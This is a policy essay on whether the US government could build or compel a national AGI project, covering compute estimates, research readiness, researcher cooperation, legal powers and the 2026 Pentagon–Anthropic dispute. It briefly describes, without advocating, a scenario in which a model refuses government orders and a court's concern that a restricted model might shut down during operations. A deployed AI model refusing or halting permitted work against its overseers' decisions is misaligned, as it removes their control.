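They measured training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a run uses. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Their first estimate goes like this:

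1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of that goes on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar buys chips that can do 22 billion operations per second. This is based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Each year after that, a dollar buys 30% more.
3. The project runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed.

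Multiplying these together gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

As a check, Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. Companies were on course to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, which would give the country chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. Using all of them for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times as much as for xAI's Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

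The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. A power station of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes around five years to build, but Berg and Ho thought that the government could redirect enough already planned capacity to one place. Energy companies were planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centres. Berg and Ho estimated that the power equipment would cost about $8 billion, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips.

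The project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had before, which would move progress forward by about a year, or half of that gain. This estimate supports the argument that merging the labs would speed things up, but not the idea that the labs need public money, since the $244 billion is hardly more than private buyers were going to spend.

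The estimate leaves out several things that would slow a real project down. The government would be most likely to start one in a crisis, and if the crisis were a war over Taiwan, the supply of advanced chips might collapse. Buying so many chips at once would push up their price. Engineers also need time to run smaller experiments before each big jump in scale, and they can't run them all at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected, possibly for this reason.

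Growth in private training runs since July 2025 has also narrowed the national project's expected lead. Epoch AI counted Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest training run has quadrupled every year since Grok 3, in line with the earlier trend, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026 and would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2027. The national project's run would then be only about ten times larger than the largest private one, instead of 500 times larger than Grok 3.

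A project that started in December 2026 would also have missed most of the three years of spending that the first calculation assumes, though it might still be able to pool chips that companies had bought for themselves. Each year of delay therefore makes a government project depend more on combining companies' existing resources and less on building new ones.

### Is AGI ready for a crash programme?

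More compute helps only if compute can solve the remaining problems. Levin and Maas asked in 2020 how anyone could tell that AGI was one Manhattan Project away. They think the answer depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. If progress depends on one deep idea, extra money doesn't help much. They say a problem is on a "runway" once its surface area is large enough for a massive effort to solve it within a few years.

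In 2020 they thought the field was most likely approaching the runway but still needed some basic discoveries. They also considered that it might already be on the runway, if existing methods would lead to AGI at a large enough scale, or that there might be no runway, because a single cheap discovery would suddenly produce AGI. In that last case, merging the labs could even be harmful, since several independent teams would probably try more ideas than one.

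Levin and Maas listed six signs that a problem is ready. The evidence in 2026 is mixed:

1. *Researchers have divided the problem into parts that would add up to AGI.* This is doubtful. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that labs have no well-defined recipe and depend on luck to a depressing extent.
2. *They can predict how much progress a given amount of compute or data will buy.* Labs have trend lines for this, but jhallard reports that some training runs still disappoint and that it takes careful work to find out why.
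3. *Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.* Labs now need enormous amounts of equipment, but a few researchers still make a big difference.
4. *Several approaches can go ahead at once.* They can, and competing labs have made different technical bets.
5. *Tests give quick results.* Small experiments do, but a 100-day training run doesn't.
6. *Well-informed people act as if the problem is ready.* This has changed most since 2020.

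When Levin and Maas wrote, no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year to spend, and the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion, so Levin and Maas reasoned that somebody would have been investing far more if AGI had looked close. By the same reasoning, an $81 billion share sale is a strong sign that insiders and investors now believe large sums can buy progress. But investors might only expect large software sales, so the share sale doesn't prove that they expect AGI.

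The private labs may in effect be running the crash programme themselves. Levin and Maas defined a crash programme as having roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, and assumed that only rich governments could afford one. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling all of the country's AI compute would give the largest project only four to five times what it had. To get ten times as much, the government would need about twice the country's total compute, and to get 100 times as much it would need more than 20 times the total. Roosevelt could multiply funding for uranium research many times over in a year or two, but no president could easily do that with AI now.

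A government might start a sprint anyway, before it is clear whether the science is ready. Levin and Maas expected attitudes to change abruptly once officials decided that a sprint could work, because those officials would assume that rival governments had noticed the same thing.

### Would the researchers cooperate?

The physicists of 1942 mostly wanted to help because they were afraid of Hitler. AI researchers might not feel the same way, and jhallard's essay imagines in detail what would happen if the government forced a lab to cooperate. It starts from a real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026, but everything after that is invented.

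In the scenario, the government first demands and gets Anthropic's existing model without the usual restrictions. Within a few months, other companies have better models. The government then obtains Anthropic's newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, the government forces the company to retrain the model without these refusals.

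Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, though they don't go on strike, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Over the next month three or four important people leave, probably starting with senior safety researchers. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which slows work unrelated to the government.

Investors then start to worry that the government might take the company's technology. The company's value falls, which makes it harder to raise money for the computing it has already promised to buy. The government can't let the company fail, so it guarantees the company's debts in exchange for board seats, more reporting and classified work. Security clearances divide the staff. Customers leave, and then so do the employees who joined for the money. The government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

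Two facts about AI researchers make this more plausible than it would be in most industries. Much of what they know is judgement and habits that nobody has written down, so the government can't seize it along with the computers. They can also afford to leave. Some core researchers have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and California law lets them move freely between competitors. Meta offered researchers from rival labs pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up with the leading American labs when jhallard wrote.

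Many researchers are also foreign citizens on work visas, or have dual citizenship. The government could pressure visa holders by speeding up renewals for people at cooperative labs and slowing them down for everyone else, but this might just as easily drive them abroad. A project that required security clearances could also lose many foreign and dual citizens at the start, much as Vannevar Bush's rule against foreign-born members kept the refugee physicists off his uranium committee in 1940.

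The financial part of the story looks even more plausible after Anthropic's listing. jhallard assumed that labs were worth about 25 times their annual revenue and owed at most tens of billions of dollars for computing. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 47 times its annual revenue (estimated by doubling the first half of 2026), and its computing commitments were far larger than jhallard assumed. A loss of confidence could therefore hurt it badly, although the $81 billion would give it some protection.

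However, the scenario is about a government coercing one unwilling lab while its competitors carry on, so it is less relevant to a consortium that the labs join willingly. It also depends on the researchers having somewhere else to go. If the government had absorbed every frontier lab, or taken all the chips, researchers who quit couldn't join another American frontier project. They could still retire, move abroad, or stay but put in little effort, but the government would lose fewer of them to competitors. Coercion might therefore work better against the whole industry than against one company, although it would be much harder to carry out.

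#### Could AI replace them?

jhallard also gives the best reply to his own argument. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. The government can't easily control a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but a lab with 15 executives and a largely automated staff would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments are good at putting pressure on executives. If this is right, a patient government could wait until the staff mattered less and then take control without much disruption.

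*Radical Optionality*, a recent paper on AI policy, reports that engineers at some frontier labs say AI writes a significant majority of the code for their next systems, up from as much as half at one lab in early 2025. Most of the daily work at a lab is software development, so this must already have made labs less dependent on ordinary programmers.

This evidence is weaker for the people who matter most in the scenario, those who decide which experiments to run and what to do when a training run goes wrong. A lab could use AI for nearly all its code and still depend on them. The Washington policy group IFP still describes substantial or full automation of AI research as something companies might achieve, and bases its proposals on what should happen if they do. jhallard is also unsure, and thinks the last 50 people in the building might keep their influence indefinitely.

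If AI research were fully automated, the government's position would be very different from its position in 1942. The research team's skill would be in the model weights, so the government could acquire it by copying them. The government would also have a much stronger reason to want control, because AI that can do its own research might give its owner a runaway lead. But it would depend on models trained by staff who had left. In jhallard's scenario, the trouble becomes serious when a model refuses orders.

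### Is Apollo a better model?

Chessen and Martell, who prefer Apollo as the model for an AGI programme, object to treating AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner victory just by existing. They expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy, so a country would benefit most by using it widely, which a secret military programme would make harder.

They also worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but many Americans came to fear it, partly because they associated it with the bomb. A secret government AI project might make people fear AI in the same way. It might also push China into a kind of contest it is good at. China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States.

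The proposed alternative is a public, civilian programme. It would help small businesses use AI, much as agricultural advice offices once helped farmers, and develop uses in education, health care and cyber defence. It would fund safety research and alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It would also build a national data store, expand the electricity supply and try through diplomacy to keep the rivalry with China from escalating.

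Chessen and Martell's programme fits a general-purpose technology better than a bomb project does, but it has little in common with Apollo. Apollo had one goal, a deadline, and a result that anyone with a television could check. Their programme has at least seven aims and no obvious endpoint. AI companies also have other customers, so the government would have less influence over them than NASA had over its contractors.

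An open programme would still need secrecy, because someone would have to guard the model weights. Chessen and Martell themselves expected that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, and wanted such models protected as national assets.

The two examples lead to different uses of public money. Chessen and Martell put the yearly cost of a programme on this scale at about $100 billion. If the government spent that on another frontier training run, it would mostly duplicate what companies are already doing. It could make more difference by funding work that companies neglect, such as safety research and less fashionable approaches to AGI, and it wouldn't need to merge any labs to do so.

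## What could the US government legally do?

A US president has many legal ways to pressure an AI lab, but very few to combine labs that want to stay separate. Congress has never passed a law about a national AGI project. Unless it does, a president would have to rely on statutes written to deal with arms production, foreign espionage and wartime shortages.

### Contract terms and blacklists

The government's mildest power is to refuse to buy unless the seller accepts its terms, as any big customer can. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A lab that wants to keep its own restrictions can turn the business down, since it has plenty of other customers.

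A supply-chain-risk designation is harsher. One law, section 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems through the supplier. Another, section 4713, covers federal purchases of information technology. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

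Hegseth also claimed that the Pentagon would stop contracting with any company that did any business with Anthropic. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, concluded that his claim went beyond the plain terms of section 3252. The big cloud companies that supply Anthropic's compute also work for the Pentagon, so if Hegseth had been right, a procurement law could have shut down a frontier lab.

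The courts have given mixed answers. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the section 4713 designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington case was still undecided then.

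Blacklisting one lab can frighten others into accepting the government's terms, but it can't merge the labs, and it drives the blacklisted lab away from government work.

### Secrecy orders and export controls

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency believes publication would harm national security. An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Violating an order can lead to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The two orders that the NSA withdrew in 1978 were issued under this law. A frontier lab can mostly avoid the law by protecting its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

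Export controls are harder to avoid. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this through a public rule, but it can also impose the requirement immediately by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. In August 2022 the department used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China and Russia without a licence.

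A similar letter could stop a lab from moving its weights to a foreign data centre. It could also affect the lab's staff, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Permanent residents are exempt, but researchers on work visas might have to stop working on the lab's best model until the department licensed them. Congress also exempted these decisions from most of the usual court challenges to government agencies. The department could therefore damage a lab quickly, but this law doesn't let it tell the lab what to build or whom to work with.

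### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Presidents have mostly used it for sanctions. Frontier labs have foreign investors and customers, so a bold government lawyer might argue that the Act covers nearly everything a lab does.

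Courts have resisted similarly broad uses of the Act. In 2020 federal judges stopped President Trump from using it to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of his emergency tariffs. But when Congress passed a specific law in 2024 requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose the American market, the Supreme Court upheld it.

Under the Act, the president can take ownership of property only after an attack or during armed hostilities, and only if the property belongs to the foreigners involved. The president therefore couldn't use the Act to take over an American lab.

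### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the most important existing law here, because it lets the president order companies to do work they don't want. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done many times. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

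#### Priority orders

The president can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. The government does this routinely, including for software. *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation puts orders rated DO ahead of ordinary orders but behind those rated DX, the rating the USCC wanted for AI supplies. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to a year in prison.

A priority order could put the government first in line for a lab's existing model, or for Nvidia's next batch of chips. It would bind Nvidia but not TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of those chips. It also wouldn't require labs to share their research with each other.

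#### Could control of chips amount to a ban?

The Act's allocation power is much broader. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what terms, as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents have hardly used it since.

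This power is the basis for the claim that the government could in effect ban private frontier training by taking all the compute that such training needs. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow the government to do this.

The plan would begin with new chips, and the government could either give its project top priority for all of them or formally allocate them to it. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing serious hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using any of the priority and allocation powers, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian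 market. Advanced AI chips are scarce enough that a president could probably make the findings.

The chips that labs and cloud companies already own would be harder to control. A lab could keep training on them for years. To stop it, the government would have to tell a company how to use its own data centres. The Commerce Department's regulations allow orders that stop a company from using certain materials or facilities, but no president has tried this on an industry as large as AI. The government would also have to decide what would happen to the businesses that depend on those data centres.

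Congress might make the plan harder to carry out. H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Act, would limit the priority and allocation powers to declared emergencies and disasters. That would be a small obstacle, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. The bill's time limit would matter more, because the president could control a material's civilian distribution for only one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

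The claim is therefore fairly plausible for new chips during a war or something close to one, but much weaker for chips that companies already own. Under H.R. 7688, the ban might also end before the project did.

#### Changing a model or handing it over

Lawyers looked closely at the Defense Production Act in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. In the best-known analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that what the Act allows depends on what the government demands.

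The government might want the same model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. It could argue that Claude, Anthropic's model, is the same product whatever the contract allows. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, so the government is demanding something Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone. By default, companies can refuse priority orders for things they don't supply, although the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who had studied the Act, thought neither side had a "slam dunk".

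The government might instead order the company to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly in the Act. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

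Rozenshtein compared this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in one of those cases refused to compel Apple, because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would have a better argument against an AI lab, because the DPA is expressly about compelling companies, unlike the general statute the FBI used.

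Rozenshtein didn't discuss an order to hand over the weights. By his reasoning, such an order would probably be harder for the government to defend than an order for access, because Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't normally sell the weights. An order for the weights would also give the government permanent possession of the company's most valuable property.

No court has settled any of this. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week and turned to the supply-chain designation instead. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers in private practice, still called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Baker notes that a company will sometimes cooperate just because the power might exist, which may explain why a government would make a threat it wasn't sure it could carry out.

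#### Voluntary agreements among competitors

Section 708 is the part of the DPA closest to a consortium. It lets the president invite rival companies to make a joint plan for national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits over what they do under the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) discusses its use during the Covid pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency reached an agreement with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies.

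Three labs could probably use section 708 to share security information, and perhaps to plan one large training run. It would protect them more reliably than the doubtful immunity the oil companies got for the Iranian consortium in the 1950s. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the section has no expiry date. But companies can refuse to take part. Congress also wrote the section for temporary cooperation, and a permanent merger would go far beyond that purpose.

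### A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act

Congress could pass a new law granting powers that none of these statutes provides. The law could make a public commission the owner of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, as the 1946 Act did with fissile material. It could also forbid private training above that level and declare the methods secret from the moment someone discovers them. A milder law, closer to the 1954 Act, would let private labs continue under licence.

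A new AI law would need some provisions that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't, because it would have to deal with shareholders, customers and models already in use. There was no large private nuclear industry to absorb in 1946.

The railways are a better precedent for that problem. A 1916 law let the president take over transport systems in wartime, and President Wilson used it in December 1917 to take control of the country's competing railways and run them as a single system. Congress then guaranteed the owners an income based on their average earnings over the previous three years, and the government returned the railways in March 1920. This shows that the government can legally combine rivals against their will if Congress has given it the power. The takeover was temporary, though, and unlike an AGI project, the railways didn't depend on a few hundred researchers who could resign.

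Congress can move quickly. The Atomic Energy Act took a little over seven months from introduction to signature, and the TikTok law took about seven weeks. jhallard assumes that a government with enough at stake will rewrite the law, and so puts little weight on what the DPA currently allows. That assumption is reasonable over several years, but existing law would matter a great deal in the first weeks of a crisis.

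### If the president doesn't wait for Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the majority, wrote a separate opinion with a test that courts still use:

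1. The president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's permission, whether stated or implied.
2. When Congress has neither given nor denied permission, his power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.
3. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize businesses in labour disputes, and had decided not to.

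A priority order for chips would belong in the first group. The government would argue that an order depriving private labs of compute belongs there too, while the labs would argue that Congress never approved anything so drastic. The major questions doctrine would strengthen the labs' argument, because under it courts are now sceptical when the government claims vast powers from vaguely worded laws.

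Seizing a lab outright would probably fall in the third group. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

One narrow seizure power survives in the military draft law. If a company refuses a compulsory order for certain military supplies, the president can take over its plant and run it, as long as the government pays fairly. The government used an earlier version to seize factories during the Second World War. But the power covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised only for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, so a general-purpose model that the public also uses is a poor fit.

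### Compensation, speech and competition

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually market value, when it takes private property, even if Congress approves the taking. Buying out Anthropic's shareholders at its November listing price would cost about $1.5 trillion. Taking only the weights wouldn't avoid the requirement to pay compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. A temporary takeover wouldn't avoid it either. After the government ran a coal mine for several months in 1943, it had to compensate the owner for some of the losses.

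The price might not stop the government from starting a takeover, since courts often decide compensation afterwards and the government has a standing fund to pay judgments. But the price makes compulsory contracts much more attractive than ownership, because under a contract the government pays only for the service it uses.

One of the clearer ways the First Amendment protects labs is by stopping the government from punishing companies that criticise it. This was central to Judge Lin's ruling. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But in April the appeals court in Washington found that Anthropic hadn't shown that the designation was chilling its speech while the case went on, MeriTalk reported.

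It is much less certain whether training a model is itself speech. If it is, an order to remove a model's refusals might force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some algorithmic decisions about what people see online are protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A lab's case would probably be stronger against an order to change the opinions a model expresses than against one to make it better at analysing satellite images.

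A "born secret" rule for AI research would raise another free-speech problem. In 1979 the government used the atomic version of the rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional. AI researchers have published far more than bomb designers did, so a court might be less willing to silence them.

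Antitrust law is a different kind of obstacle because Congress can waive it. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly, and merging all the leading labs would be an obvious example. Large companies must notify the government before they merge and then wait, usually for 30 days. Even if the Justice Department did not object, a state could sue to undo the merger.

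### Combining three labs

Suppose a president wants three labs to train one model together. Labs A and B are independent companies and are willing to join. Lab C belongs to a large technology company that refuses.

Without a new law, the president could try the following:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence. The official consults the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission about a voluntary agreement.
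2. A and B negotiate the agreement under government supervision. The attorney general confirms in writing that no option less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose, and the government publishes it. It can last up to five years.
3. The Commerce Department gives the programme's chip orders top priority. This depends on Congress having renewed the Defense Production Act.
4. A and B spend their own money, plus whatever agencies can spare. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all its DPA work in the 2027 budget, only a quarter of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. It wanted much of that for chemicals, minerals and munitions.
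5. The government puts pressure on C. It can demand priority access to C's existing model and try to divert C's new chips. C would probably go straight to court, where a judge could suspend the orders within days.

At this point, A and B are cooperating, and C is short of chips but still independent. The president can't order C's researchers to join, because the DPA's power to compel contracts doesn't cover employment contracts. A and B are still separate companies. Their boards and usually their shareholders would have to approve a full merger, the antitrust agencies would have to let it proceed, and it would have to survive any lawsuit by a state.

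With an act of Congress, the president wouldn't need C's consent. One law could create a public corporation, transfer the three labs' frontier models and equipment to it, exempt it from antitrust law, fund it, and ban anyone else from training frontier models. The law would need a majority in the House, normally 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature.

C's owner would still sue, but the suit would be more likely to raise the price than to stop the transfer. The government would also have to separate C from its parent company, whose other products might run on the same chips. The researchers could still resign. Congress could offer them high salaries and leave them no other frontier lab in the country to join, but the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would prevent it from forcing them to work as civilians.

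## How far had the US government gone by December 2026?

By December 2026 the US government had used contract terms, blacklists and export controls against frontier labs, and had threatened one with the Defense Production Act. It hadn't merged any labs or started an AGI programme of its own. Its control over the labs had grown, mostly during 2026, but the number of projects had stayed the same.

### The memorandum and the Genesis Mission

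On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to make more use of frontier models and to watch more closely for foreign threats against American AI companies. It also assigned a government institute to test new models for dangerous capabilities, if the companies agreed. Officials would learn more about the labs but gain no power to direct them, and the memorandum assumed that several private companies would keep competing.

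The Trump administration was at first even less interested in oversight. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the administration wanted American dominance in AI and preferred to leave the companies alone until existing law had clearly failed.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is building a shared platform for science, although it sounded far more ambitious. The order compared it to the Manhattan Project and said the United States was in a decisive technological race, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. The platform connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and research data with AI models that help scientists plan experiments and analyse results. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, for example, is making a detailed computer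 simulation of its main fusion experiment. Argonne National Laboratory will host two AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle, and Oak Ridge, which once enriched uranium for the bomb, expects one new machine in 2026 and another in 2028.

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The programme therefore gives these competing labs another customer.

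An executive order can't appropriate money, so Genesis depends on funds that Congress gives the Energy Department and that the department moves from other work. Critics complain that the administration cut other science programmes and then moved money to Genesis, and that it gave researchers only six weeks to write proposals. The funding is also too small for a crash programme. Spending the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year would cost $122 billion today, more than double the department's entire annual budget of roughly $50 billion.

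Genesis gave the government more AI equipment, but no say in what the labs train.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of this dispute. In this August ruling, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side contested.

The government and Anthropic had been on good terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and after 18 months of vetting the Pentagon cleared the company to support classified projects up to top secret. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received similar agreements that month, and OpenAI had received one in June, so the Pentagon already had agreements with four labs.

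#### The contested terms

Military users had a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

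The Pentagon objected that a supplier could end up with a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly do that. But the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

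#### The threats and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

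Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Within days the Treasury and several other agencies had cut off access to Claude.

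Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, dated three days after the public announcements, in which Michael partly blamed Anthropic for becoming more hostile in the press. Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

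#### The rulings

The courts have left Anthropic partly blacklisted. In August Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. It found the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in its information systems, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

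On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

#### What the Pentagon gained

The Pentagon never got the terms it wanted from Anthropic. It bought from other companies instead, giving up a model that Hegseth admired. The Pentagon's influence over the industry probably still rose, because every other lab could see the consequences of refusing. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

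The number of projects stayed the same. Hegseth's order to contractors might have reduced it by one if it had cut Anthropic off from its cloud suppliers, but that would have ended Anthropic's project without adding anything to the others.

Hegseth could walk away because he had other suppliers. If one private company had run the country's only frontier lab, he would have had to accept its terms or compel it to change them. The government gets some of its bargaining power from competition between the labs, and a merger would remove that source of power unless the government also took control of the merged lab.

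Other officials still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April 2026 the company gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Journalists reported around mid-April that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### A voluntary system for testing models

Mythos helped change the administration's view of testing. If a model could find serious flaws in the software that banks and power companies use, officials wanted time to fix the flaws before anyone could buy access. Trump called off one version of an executive order in May and signed a narrower one on 2 June, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access before a model's release, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version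 of AI executive order* (2026) reports, but the final version reduced the request to up to 30 days.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that works roughly like this:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
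3. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The company and the government can choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities get time to repair their systems.

A company can decline to take part at any stage. The order also expressly doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

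Frazier and Rozenshtein had suggested something stronger in May. They wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act's industry survey power to ask the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. The June order has no such survey, so officials still depend on what the companies choose to tell them about unreleased models. The agencies were also short of staff. The government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, which got several jobs under the order, had lost about a third of its workforce.

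The order gave the government better information and an earlier warning, but hardly any new power. It was open to every developer, so it didn't favour one lab. Its promise about licences covered only the order's own testing system, so the Commerce Department still had its older power over exports, and used it ten days later.

### The order that took two models offline

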